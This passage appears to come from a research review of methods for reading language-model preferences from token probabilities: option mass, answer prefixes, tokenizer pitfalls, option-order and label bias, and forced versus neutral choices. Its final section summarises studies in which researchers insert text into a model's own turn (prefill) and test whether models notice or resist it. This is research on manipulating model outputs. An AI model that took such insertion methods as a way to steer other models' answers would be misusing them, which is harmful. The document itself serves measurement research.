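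Guo and colleagues tried a similar warning. They put the quoted question between BEGIN and END markers and asked the model not to answer it, but Qwen3 4B's option mass remained below one half on 43 of 64 questions, compared with 2 for the prefix. Adding a sentence explaining that the letter instruction was for the readers left the median below one half on all eight models they tried. A second added sentence, which told the model that its own task was to forecast, fixed three of them. They also tried two completely rewritten prompts. With both, six of the eight models never had an answer letter as the most probable token, but Phi-3 did on 20 of 64 questions with one prompt and SmolLM2 did on 7 with the other. Better wording can solve the problem, but a researcher has to look at the probabilities to know whether it has.

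### Quoted tasks in preference questions

Preference prompts often quote instructions as well. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* used 6,000 tasks from sources including real user requests and maths problems, and showed the model two at a time. The model could start doing one of the tasks instead of choosing between them.

In *Social Priors*, the prompt quoted two tasks and told the model to give its choice, A or B, on the first line. The option mass was 1.000 for every model across 2,272 comparisons each. These models included Qwen3 32B, which had an option mass of 0.004 in the forecasting experiment. The option mass was probably higher here because the preference prompt asked for a specific first line and its creative and tedious tasks did not end by asking for a letter.

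Option mass can't show which question the model is answering when the quoted text uses the same labels as the preference question. Guo and colleagues found such an overlap in OpenCompass, a software package for testing models. In one of its settings, a model grades exam answers with A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", and the prompt quotes an exam question with its own options A to D. The researchers used Llama 3 8B as the grader and reordered the exam options so that the right answer's letter sometimes matched the letter of the wrong verdict. Across 500 pairs of prompts, the grader gave the wrong verdict 44 times when the letters matched and once when the right answer was C or D.

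A preference study could have the same fault if one of the tasks it offers the model is a multiple-choice question. If the model answered that question instead of choosing between the tasks, its answer would look like a choice of task, and the option mass would still be high. Using labels that don't appear in any of the tasks would avoid this.

### High option mass and useless numbers

The forecasts can be checked against actual outcomes, so Guo and colleagues could test whether the prefix made the forecasts more useful. Three Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B each wrote notes on 240 passages, answered the questions from their own notes, and forecast whether they had answered correctly. The researchers turned each set of choice probabilities into one forecast by averaging the five numbers, weighted by their probabilities.

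They used two measures. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast as a fraction and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. These are the averages for Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B:

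| Forecast | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No prefix | 0.493 | 0.475 |
| With prefix | 0.615 | 0.254 |
| Quoted instruction deleted, no prefix | 0.565 | 0.271 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Always the model's actual success rate | 0.500 | 0.215 |

Without the prefix, the forecasts ranked successes and failures no better than chance, but they didn't look random. The option 10 had the highest choice probability on 78% to 98% of the passages, depending on the model. The models answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, but anyone who saw only these forecasts would have concluded that they expected to fail.

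The prefix raised the AUC by 0.122 (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.199), but the Brier score was still slightly worse than the score from always answering 50%. Deleting the quoted instruction also brought the median option mass above 0.9998 for these models, but gave a lower AUC than the prefix. A high option mass shows only that the model is about to produce one of the permitted answers, not that the answer is good.

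Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar conclusion about exam-style questions in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. Other signs that a measurement is working well can also mislead. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) compared 880 combinations of model, prompt and scoring rule on 189 interviews. How consistently a combination scored the eight symptoms was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with how well it ranked people who screened positive for depression above those who didn't.

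### Low option mass and useful numbers

The reverse can happen too. Guo and colleagues tested lm-polygraph, an open-source library for estimating how uncertain a model is. In one of its methods, P(True), the model sees a question and the answer it gave earlier, and has to say whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The library then measures the probability that the reply starts with "True".

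The Qwen3 models were rarely about to write "True" or "False". On 500 MMLU exam questions, the most probable token was usually an answer letter, and often C or D, which the true-or-false question doesn't offer. On 500 questions from TriviaQA, a general knowledge test without lettered options, the most probable token was usually "(A" or "(B". The median combined probability of "True" and "False" was below 1 in 10 million on both tests.

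The table shows how well four readings separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones, measured by AUC and averaged over the three Qwen3 models.

| Reading | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" (the library's method) | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" as a share of "True" and "False" | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "(A" as a share of "(A" and "(B" | 0.563 | 0.857 |
| A as a share of A and B, after a prefix | 0.632 | 0.868 |

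Renormalising "True" and "False" at the original position worked about as well as adding a prefix, although the model was about to write something else. To see why the raw probability did so much worse, let *M* be the combined probability of the two words and *R* the share that goes to "True". Then

$$\ln p(\text{True}) = \ln M + \ln R$$

*R* contains the model's judgement of the answer. *M* depends on how likely the model is to write either word, which can vary for unrelated reasons. For Qwen3 4B on MMLU, *R* alone had an AUC of 0.674, but *M* tended to be smaller when the answer was right. Combining them lowered the AUC to 0.423, which is worse than guessing.

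Low option mass is therefore a warning that needs follow-up. Renormalising fixed the true-or-false scores but did not improve the forecasts, and the researchers could tell only because they knew the right answers. A preference study has no right answers to check against, so it is safer to change the prompt until the option mass is high.

### Missing spaces and shared tokens

Some of the low values in the first table are caused by the chat template rather than the quoted question. The templates for Mistral and Falcon end without a space or line break after the marker that opens the reply, so the models' next token is often the missing space. When the researchers added the space, a digit became Mistral's most probable next token on 63 of 64 questions. *Mind the Gap* studied a related problem, a misplaced space after "Answer:", but here the template causes the problem, and researchers won't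 see it unless they print the full prompt.

Phi-3 has a different fault. With the original prompt, its tokenizer puts the same word-boundary marker in front of each of the five numbers. All the options then start with the same token, so you can't tell from its probability which number the model favours. The prefix fixed this by ending in a space, which left the digits as the first tokens.

Fixing low option mass can leave the options with the same first token. G-Eval, a method for having a model rate summaries, uses a prompt that ends in "Coherence:". Adding a space before each rating raised Qwen3 4B's option mass from about 0.00001 to 0.994. But all five ratings then started with the same space token, so every summary got the same first-token score. A preference study that scored " (A)" and " (B)" with their leading space would have the same problem, since these shared a first token in all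 eleven models whose tokenizers Guo and colleagues checked. Putting the opening bracket in the prefix avoids this.

Two coding mistakes can make a shared token harder to notice. The first is adding up the options' first-token probabilities without removing duplicates. In one test, this gave an impossible total of 4.985, but two options sharing a token with probability 0.4 would give 0.8, which looks plausible. The second is tokenising each option on its own instead of after the prompt. For Mistral, this gave an apparent option mass of 0.45, which was the probability of a bare space marker. The true option mass was about 4 in a million.

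Answers with several tokens need a further check, because the first token gives only an upper limit on the probability of the whole answer. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had models choose a whole number from 0 to 30. Where a tokenizer splits 23 into two digits, they multiplied the probability of "2" by the probability of "3" after it. They counted "2" as an answer only if the reply ended there. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) checks whether the model would complete the intended answer, and sets that answer's probability to zero if it wouldn't. It also keeps the leftover probability as "other" instead of dividing it among the permitted answers.

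### A procedure for preference questions

Guo and colleagues recommend six checks. For the question about the report and the poem, with the prefix "I prefer option (", they could run in this order:

1. Print the end of the prompt exactly as the model receives it. It should stop right after the bracket. For a reading without a prefix, test whether adding a space or line break changes the most probable token.
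2. Tokenise each label as a continuation of that prompt and confirm that A and B have different first tokens.
3. Calculate the option mass for every question and look at the lowest values as well as the median.
4. Find the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. If it isn't a label, it may show what went wrong: a space points to the template, and the first word of a poem suggests that the model has started the task.
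5. Let the model continue from the scored position on a sample of questions and read the results. After "A", it should close the bracket and treat the letter as its choice.
6. If any check fails, change the wording or the prefix and repeat all of them. Then compare the results with evidence from outside the measurement.

How high the option mass should be depends on how much uncertainty the study can accept. Guo and colleagues treat a median below 0.5 as a failure, while Montero-Porras and colleagues left out any case below 0.90 from analyses that needed the full distribution. A simple bound helps with the choice. If the option mass is *M* and the choice probability of A is *q*, and every reply that starts with a label does choose that option, the probability that the model ends up choosing A is between

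$$Mq \quad\text{and}\quad Mq + (1 - M)$$

The lower limit assumes that none of the other replies choose A, and the upper limit assumes that they all do. With *q* = 0.75, an option mass of 0.96 gives a range of 72% to 76%. At 0.90 the range is 67.5% to 77.5%, and at 0.5 it is 37.5% to 87.5%, which is too wide to show whether the model chooses A more often than not. These limits apply to replies that follow the same prompt and prefix, so they can't correct for a prefix that changes the model's choice.

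The tokenisation checks also apply to preference questions, because they depend only on the text and the tokenizer. Applying the other checks is an inference, since the study contains no preference questions. The last check changes the most, because Guo and colleagues compared forecasts with actual answers, whereas a preference researcher has to look for indirect evidence, such as whether the readings match the choices the model makes in freely written replies. Pairs with a predictable answer can also help. For example, if a model appears indifferent between being trusted with something important and helping to defraud elderly people, the measurement is probably at fault.

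The study's main comparison is also limited to one forecasting prompt, one fixed note and 64 reading questions, on models with at most 32 billion parameters. The P(True) test also included Qwen2.5 72B, where "True" and "False" again had almost no probability, so the mismatch isn't confined to small models. The researchers needed the probability of every token and didn't test models behind commercial interfaces. They couldn't explain why deleting the quoted instruction roughly halved Mistral's already tiny option mass, or predict what kind of token would replace the answer letters when they changed the instruction.

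## How much of the result comes from option order, labels and the forced choice?

A model can answer the right question and still choose an option partly because it comes first or has the label A. Researchers usually deal with this by asking each question twice, swapping the options the second time, and combining the two readings. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, ran every pair of activities in both orders. Swapping also lets researchers compare the effect of position with that of the options' content.

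### Separating content from position

Suppose a model compares options X and Y. When X comes first, as A, its choice probability is 0.75. When X comes second, as B, its choice probability is 0.40, so the model now favours Y. To split this result into two parts, assume that the log-odds of choosing X are the sum of a content effect *c*, which is the same in both prompts, and a position effect *b*, which helps whichever option comes first:

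$$\ell_{\text{first}} = c + b = 1.10, \qquad \ell_{\text{second}} = c - b = -0.41$$

Half the sum of the two log-odds gives a slight preference for X, *c* = 0.35, and half the difference gives the effect of coming first, *b* = 0.75. The order effect is about twice as large as the preference, so swapping the options changes which one is more probable.

Converting the content effect back to a single probability gives 0.586, while averaging the two readings, 0.75 and 0.40, gives 0.575. These results are close, but a stronger position effect widens the gap. With a content effect of *c* = 2 and a position effect of *b* = 3, the choice probabilities in the two orders would be 0.993 and 0.269. Their average is 0.63, while the content effect alone corresponds to 0.88.

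The average probability is how often the model would choose X if the order were random, whatever causes the position effect. The average log-odds estimates how the model would choose if position had no influence. Researchers studying preferences usually want the second quantity, but this estimate assumes that the effects of preference and position add.

A single pair can't test that assumption, because two readings always give exactly one value for *c* and one for *b*. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply it across many pairs. They give each option *i* a score $s_i$ and each model *k* one position effect $b_k$:

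$$\ln \frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)} = s_i - s_j \pm b_k$$

The sign is positive when option *i* comes first. If the position effect varied a lot between pairs, this formula would fit the data badly. Cai and colleagues also show that averaged probabilities generally don't fit any single set of scores. In the example with *b* = 3, doubling the content effect from 2 to 4 more than triples the log-odds of the averaged probability, from 0.54 to 1.86.

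Cai and colleagues also worked out which study designs can separate the position effect from preferences about content. Showing each pair in both orders is enough, and in some designs one order per pair is enough. If X comes before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, adding the three log-odds cancels the content effects and leaves 3*b*, three times the position effect. But if a creative task always comes first and a tedious one second, no analysis can separate a preference for creative tasks from a preference for the first option.

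Some data contradict the assumption that each model has a single position effect. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed experiments on whether models favour texts written by models, and by themselves in particular. Option order determined the choice for about 42% of the items. For Llama 3.1 70B, it determined the choice for 72% of the product descriptions that Llama had written and 26% of those from other models. Averaging over orders made this difference in position effects look like a difference in preference. Over all trials, Llama chose its own descriptions less often than those of other models, by 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the items where it made the same choice in both orders, the gap was 0.019 in the opposite direction.

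### Labels and places in the list

In the worked example, X was listed first and labeled A, so the position effect of 0.75 combines the effects of order and label. A researcher can separate them by also printing the labels in reverse, so that the first option is labeled B. The last two rows of this table add invented results for that layout.

| Place of X | Label of X | Log-odds of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
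| First | A | 1.10 |
| Second | B | −0.41 |
| First | B | 0.50 |
| Second | A | 0.19 |

The effects of position and label add up to 0.75, which is half the difference between the first two rows. The position effect minus the label effect is about 0.15, which is half the difference between the last two. The effect of being first is therefore about 0.45, and the effect of being labeled A is about 0.30.

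*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models on exam questions. Llama 30B got 53.1% of the MMLU questions right with the answer options in their original order. Its score rose to 68.2% when the researchers moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D.

To find the cause of the bias, they shuffled the option letters, so that B might come first, or removed them. They measured the bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across answer letters or positions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 percentage points in the usual layout, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. They concluded that models mainly favour certain letters, and that preferences for a position in the list are weaker and less regular. But removing the letters also changed the task, because GPT-3.5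 Turbo then had to write out the whole option. For two Llama 2 models, the bias rose slightly on some tests when the letters were removed.

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a correction, which assumes that the probability of each letter is proportional to a prior for that letter times a probability that depends only on the content. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so with two options the correction amounts to the calculation above. They estimate the prior by rotating the options on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and apply it to the rest. A preference study can usually test both orders of every pair, which avoids assuming that the prior is the same for every question.

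Correcting for option order can remove most of a model's apparent preference on opinion questions. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested a range of models on questions from the American Community Survey, a US government survey, and found that all of them had a substantial bias towards choosing A. The bias was about as strong in chat-tuned models as in base models. After the researchers averaged over every possible option order, the base models' answers were close to uniform.

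Some newer models favour a particular label, while others favour a particular position. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked 59 model versions to choose among labels that the prompt described as meaningless. With the labels ZK, MP, RV and QT, one version of Cohere's Command chose RV in 47 of 48 valid replies, wherever it appeared. Grok 3 chose the first option in all 50 of its replies, whatever the label. Across the study, the share of first-place choices differed from the one quarter expected by chance in 477 of 711 tests, with 266 above and 211 below. A correction that assumes models favour the first option would therefore often adjust the results in the wrong direction.

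A model's position effect can also change direction with the format of the question. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found mostly small order and label effects, except in GPT-5 mini. That model favoured the first-listed option by up to 16 percentage points when restating its view openly, but the last-listed one by up to 23 points on yes-or-no questions and 13 points in a forced choice. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model choosing between images took the first one in 52% of calls, compared with 28% for an even split, even after two-character codes replaced the letter labels.

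### When order matters most

Position has little influence when one option is clearly right. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the options of three sets of classification questions through every position, and Gemma 4 31B changed its answer on 0% to 2.4% of the items. Satla and Nagaraj's meaningless labels are the opposite case, because their content gives the model no reason to choose any of them. Preference questions can fall anywhere between these extremes. Swapping the options should not change a model's choice between trusted work and fraud, but it may change its choice between a report and a poem.

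A position effect that is small on average can still distort individual measurements. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten responses to each of 2,182 dilemmas, with each response reflecting the norms of a different group of cultures. The association between position and choice was negligible, with Cramér's V (which runs from 0 to 1) between 0.05 and 0.09. But this result pools all the models, so opposite biases in different models could cancel out. Even in the pooled data, 15.5% of the Eastern European response's selections came when it was listed first, whereas an even spread across positions would give 10%.

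Satla and Nagaraj also found changes that the total score didn't show. GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 reasoning questions correctly both before and after they changed the labels, but 11 of its answers were different. Five became wrong, five became right, and one changed from one wrong answer to another. Repeating the original prompt changed four answers, so random variation explains some of the changes but probably not all. Similarly, a preference study could find the same average score for an activity under two layouts even though several choices had reversed.

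Position effects are largest in close comparisons. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models judge pairs of summaries of equal length. When forced to choose, the judges picked the same position in both orders for between 24% (GPT-OSS 120B) and 53% (DeepSeek V3.1) of pairs. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, whether first or second. DeepSeek, for example, favoured the first summary when the article came before the pair and the second when it came after. A position effect measured in one layout may therefore not carry over to another.

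### The dispute over *Utility Engineering*

The best-known argument about order effects in preference research concerns *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew up 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had models choose between two at a time by answering only "A" or "B". For each pair, they sampled ten answers in each order and pooled all 20 into one probability. They fitted utilities to these choices and concluded that large models have coherent values.

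Critics pointed to pairs where the order of the options affected the answer more than the outcomes did. One critic reran the code with token probabilities and asked GPT-4o-mini to choose between saving a person from terminal illness and receiving $30. The model gave the money a probability of 68% when saving the person was listed first, but gave saving the person 99.999% when it was listed second.

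The numbers are uncertain. One of the paper's authors tried the prompt and got over 95% for the life. When the critic repeated it, he or she sometimes got about 60% for the money and sometimes about 90% for the life. If the original readings are accurate, the log-odds for the life are −0.75 and 11.51, which gives a content effect of 5.4 in favour of the life and a position effect of 6.1 in favour of the second option.

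Mazeika and colleagues replied in an added appendix that always picking one position is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. A person with no preference might also say "A" each time. Averaging over both orders then gives each option 50%, which is the right value for indifference. In their examples of pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o usually favoured A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured B. GPT-4o always answered A when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but when they changed the sum to $1,000 or $10,000, its choice no longer depended on the order. Order effects were rarer in larger models, and the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better when fitted to averages over both orders. The critic who had reported the $30 case said the point about indifference made sense.

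However, the same evidence fits a plain position bias. If position simply adds to the log-odds, it will decide close pairs, but content will outweigh it when the sum of money changes enough. Removing it will also improve predictions, whether or not it expressed anything. Averaging the two orders gives 50% both for a model that weighed the outcomes and found them equal and for one that ignored them and always wrote A. The $30 case is also hard to explain as indifference, because the content effect is large. When the critic reworded the question to make clear that the person would die if the model took the money, the model chose to save the life more than 99.9% of the time in both orders. The reversal may therefore have come from an unclear question rather than a lack of preference.

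The $30 case also shows a problem with averaging probabilities. The average probability of choosing the life is 66%, which looks like a mild preference, but averaging the log-odds gives 99.5%. If the effects add, pooling sampled answers makes a strong preference look weak here, rather than recovering indifference.

Pairs with a clear favourite could separate the two accounts. If a model picks one position because it is indifferent between the options, order should have no effect on these pairs. If position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, the effect should remain. For example, with a content effect of 6 and a position effect of 3 in log-odds, the favourite would have a probability of 99.99% in one order and 95% in the other. Ten sampled answers in the second order would all name the favourite about 60% of the time, so sampling would often miss the difference, but token probabilities would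 show it.

If GPT-4o really is indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should choose each equally often over a third outcome, such as a holiday or a new laptop. A small increase to $3,200 should also make it choose the money whether it is listed first or second. A model with a fixed bias towards A would keep answering A until the extra money outweighed the bias. The published steps of $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000 are too far apart to show this difference.

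The summaries in Zarei and colleagues give some indirect evidence on whether judges forced to choose go by position when they would otherwise answer "Equal". When "Equal" was an option, pairs that judges called equal in both orders had an average text similarity of 0.893, against 0.865 for pairs that got a definite verdict in both orders. Under the forced choice, pairs decided by position were hardly more alike than the rest (0.876 against 0.868). If judges were using position in place of "Equal", we would expect a larger difference. But text similarity is only a rough guide to equal quality, and Zarei and colleagues think judges do fall back on position when they can't tell the summaries apart.

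Both accounts give a reason to ask in both orders, and they differ mainly on what a result near 50% means. The indifference account is plausible for pairs like the car and the $3,000, but the evidence doesn't show that it explains order effects in general. Publishing the result from each order, not only the average, would let readers check.

### Does the forced choice create the preference?

A model with no preference still has to answer A or B when the prompt allows nothing else. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested how much this affects a widely discussed result from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o seems to value lives differently by country. GPT-4o compared the same 11 countries in both directions. Some countries ranked above others on a four-point scale without a midpoint, but when a five-point scale included "No preference", GPT-4o chose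 that option for every pair.

Indifference plus a habit of picking one position can't easily explain both results, because using both directions on the four-point scale should have cancelled the habit. GPT-4o seems to have had some content-related tendency that appeared only when it couldn't stay neutral. Khan and colleagues regard the hierarchy as a product of the question format. Alternatively, training may have taught the model to answer neutrally whenever a question compares the worth of lives, and the forced choice may expose a real but weak lean. Which result matters depends on the use. A system that is always allowed to decline to rank people would behave like the five-point version, while one that must allocate a scarce resource might behave more like the four-point version.

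*Mind the Gap*, the study of stated and revealed values mentioned earlier, tested 24 models with and without the option of a neutral answer. For stated preferences, the researchers paired 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in both orders and with five wordings, and asked which should take priority. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which each of two actions supports certain values. In the forced version, the model had to pick one side, while in the expanded version it could also answer that the two were equal or that it depended. The models wrote their answers, and GPT-4o-mini sorted them into four categories: one side, the other side, equal, or depends.

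When neutral answers were available, models chose them for 48.2% to 100% of the questions about stated preferences. Qwen3 8B mostly answered that it depended. On the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly still chose a side, while Mistral's 8B models were neutral on nearly every one.

The researchers then ranked the values by how often each one won. They compared the stated and revealed rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

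| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Match between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher overall; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The middle row suggests that many forced answers about abstract values are weak or arbitrary, and that the choices a model makes when it could have stayed neutral better predict what it does in a dilemma. In this condition, more capable models also tended to have better matches (a correlation of 0.58 over 16 models), but there was no such relationship in the other two conditions.

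The bottom row is harder to interpret because the researchers excluded neutral answers from the rankings. The stated part has 1,200 questions, so if a model is neutral on 90% of them, only 120 choices remain to rank 16 values. A low correlation may then reflect too little data rather than a conflict between words and actions. The researchers also consider the correlation unreliable in this condition, and they excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time.

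The neutrality rates are also hard to interpret. Two of the four answers were neutral, so a model that picked at random would be neutral half the time, close to the lowest rate for stated preferences. The neutral answers were always C and D, so a model that favored later options or those letters would also choose them more often. The rates also combine two different answers, since "equal" expresses indifference, while "it depends" means that the question leaves out something the model would need to know.

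The researchers also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it made the match worse for the Claude models.

### Adding "no preference" to a prefixed question

For the question about the report and the poem, a researcher could add "(C) no preference" and read three probabilities at the scored position. The probability of C, averaged over orders, shows how often the model would decline to choose. The log-odds between A and B show which way it leans when it chooses. As with refusals, researchers should report C's probability separately instead of dividing it between A and B. C's position and label can also affect the result, so the researcher should rotate all three options.

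Offering a neutral answer doesn't reliably remove order effects. When Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" to their overall comparison, the judges' verdicts changed with the order more often in six of the eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5 mini switched from one winner to the other on fewer pairs than before, but on 26% of pairs it answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. DeepSeek almost never answered "Equal", but the share of its verdicts that changed with the order still rose from 53% to 70% in that layout, because adding the third option changed its choices between the other two.

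Results were better when the judges rated four qualities separately and wrote an analysis before each comparison. Adding both the analysis and the "Equal" option cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. But much of the consistency came from "Equal" verdicts, which the judges gave in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons. They picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%.

An answer prefix can hide a model's lack of preference even when a neutral option is available. "I prefer option (" is a natural way to begin an answer of A or B, but an odd way to say that one has no preference. Suppose that without a prefix a model would choose A in 20% of replies, B in 10% and the neutral option, C, in 70%. Suppose also that 1% of the replies choosing A or B begin with this prefix, but only 0.1% of those choosing C do. Applying Bayes' rule as before, the probabilities after the prefix are 54% for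 A, 27% for B and 19% for C. The ratio of A to B is still 2 to 1, but the model now appears to have a preference 81% of the time instead of 30%.

The option mass would be high in both cases, so it would not reveal the problem. A prefix such as "My answer is (" fits all three options better. Zarei, Khan and their colleagues used written answers, as did *Mind the Gap*, so their neutrality rates don't show how large this effect is in practice. To measure it, a researcher could compare the probability of C under both prefixes with the share of neutral answers in replies sampled without a prefix. Running the two-option question as well would show whether adding C changes the log-odds between A and B, as the "Equal" option did for DeepSeek.

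## Do models notice that the prefix is not their own text?

The researcher writes the prefix "I prefer option (", and the model supplies the choice probabilities that follow. If the model can tell that it didn't write the prefix, it might continue it differently from its own text, and the probabilities would partly reflect its reaction to the prefix. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* tested this with preference questions, although the inserted text was longer than a typical answer prefix and argued for one of the options.

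### The experiment

The researchers had GPT-5 write 3,000 either-or questions about everyday tastes, such as "Tea or coffee?", and kept 1,527 after removing duplicates. They avoided politics, ethical controversies and questions with factual answers, because a model that backs away from an inserted statement about wanting power, for example, may be objecting to the statement rather than recognising that it didn't write it.

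GPT-5 also wrote seven paraphrases of each question, all worded to press the model to pick one option. The researchers kept a question for a model only if it chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 was consistent in this way on 652 questions, and the other seven models on 346 to 673. The experiment therefore leaves out close pairs, where a model's choice is easiest to change.

The researchers then inserted text on the model's side of the conversation that argued for or against its usual choice. They used three kinds of text:

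- the opening of a reply, about 25 words long and cut off in mid-sentence
- the start of a passage of reasoning, also cut off
- a complete earlier reply, after which the user asks for a final answer.

In the main experiments, the researchers got the inserted text by asking the tested model, in a separate request, to argue for that option. The text was foreign only in that the model hadn't written it in the same conversation.

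The two outcomes were detection and resistance. Detection means the model disowned the text when asked in a follow-up question whether someone had inserted any of its earlier words. It had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. Resistance means the model's final position no longer agreed with the inserted text, as judged by GPT-5. Hedged answers also counted as resistance.

### Detecting without resisting, and the reverse

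When the inserted text argued against Opus 4.5's usual choice, the model detected 35% of the reply openings, 34% of the reasoning passages and 9% of the earlier replies. It never identified its own text as inserted. Detection and resistance often did not occur together, as this table shows. The last two columns are calculated from the others by subtraction.

| Inserted text | Detected but complied | Resisted but not detected | Both | Neither |
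|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply opening | 28% | 12% | 7% | 53% |
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% | 23% | 41% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% | 5% | 63% |

The setup in the first row is the closest to an answer prefix. In 28% of cases, Opus 4.5 continued in favour of an option it didn't usually choose and then said that some of the text was not its own. A researcher who looked only at its choice would have missed this. In another 12%, it went back to its usual answer but claimed the whole reply as its own.

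When the model resisted the inserted text, it usually finished the sentence first. One inserted opening praised colour-coded folders and broke off at "in ways that text labels simply". Opus 4.5 continued with "cannot match. Actually, I'd lean toward text labels". The probabilities at the end of the inserted text would have shown only how the model was about to complete the sentence. A model could likewise write B after "I prefer option (", close the bracket and then change its mind, which is another reason to read some complete continuations.

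The detection rates depend heavily on the follow-up question. The standard question told the model that someone might have tampered with its text. Detection was less accurate when the researchers only asked whether the model had written every word. Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning with the most effective question, so the 35% figure is not an upper limit on what the model can detect. That figure also doesn't show how often the model detects an insertion without being asked.

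### Style and disagreement

The researchers had four other models reword the inserted text without changing the position it argued for. This let them compare how an unfamiliar style and arguing against the model's usual choice affect each outcome. The next table gives odds ratios, the numbers by which each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome. A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio of 4.73 would raise a detection rate of 10% to 34%.

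| Model | Detection: another model's style | Detection: opposes usual choice | Resistance: another model's style | Resistance: opposes usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 1.60 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 | 1.13 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 | 0.71 | 6.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 | 3.72 | 0.61 | 13.5 |

Whether the Claude models detected inserted text depended mainly on its style, and whether they resisted it depended mainly on whether it opposed their usual choice. Style also seemed to affect Opus 4.5's resistance, but this effect disappeared in a second analysis that allowed for differences between questions. Unlike the Claude models, Gemini 3 Flash detected inserted text equally often whether or not it had been reworded. The other four models almost never disowned inserted text, but they too resisted it much more often when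 it opposed their usual choice.

Two further experiments fit this explanation. In the first, the researchers showed each model five of its own ordinary replies before asking it to write the text for insertion. This made the imitation of its style closer, and Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 35% to 0% for reply openings and from 34% to 6% for reasoning. In the second, they added back questions on which Opus 4.5 had been less consistent across the seven paraphrases. It resisted less on these questions but detected insertions about as often.

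The researchers also had another model sort the reasons Opus 4.5 gave when it denied writing a text. For reply openings, 77% of its explanations mentioned a mismatch with its usual voice, and 57% mentioned claims to experiences or preferences that it doesn't have. In one case, it objected to a stated liking for chewy gummies because it can't taste. These explanations may not give the real cause, but the rewording experiment supports the one about voice. For inserted reasoning, nearly all the explanations cited odd structure, mainly a visible tag that Opus 4.5 rarely writes when answering casual questions. The 34% detection rate for reasoning may therefore be partly due to how the researchers inserted it.

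### What this implies for a neutral prefix

"I prefer option (" doesn't argue for either option, so it gives the model no position to resist. The model could more plausibly notice that it didn't write the prefix, because the style may be unfamiliar. In the study's sample replies, Opus 4.5 tends to name its choice in bold or write "I'd lean toward". The words "I prefer" also imply that the model has preferences, which was one of the things it objected to. "My answer is (" avoids that implication.

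Sofroniew and colleagues used a single open bracket, which is safer still because it has almost no style to recognise. A wordier prefix might have been a problem, since their model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, detected 66% of the inserted openings in the prefill study.

These are inferences, because the study didn't test a neutral prefix or measure the probabilities of the options. The nearest evidence comes from factual questions. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started Llama 3.1 8B's replies with "Given the question, my answer is:". This changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of three question sets. Starting replies with the most probable token that didn't begin the correct answer lowered accuracy by about 7 to 15 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

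The contrast supports distinguishing neutral prefixes from those that favour an answer, although a preference question has no correct answer to keep the reply stable.

### Short prefixes can still have an effect

Models can notice a prefix as short as one word. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers made a model's reply begin with the out-of-place word "bread", and the model's next turn described the word as an accident. When they also inserted a representation of "bread" into the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the next turn described it as intentional. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this pattern most strongly.

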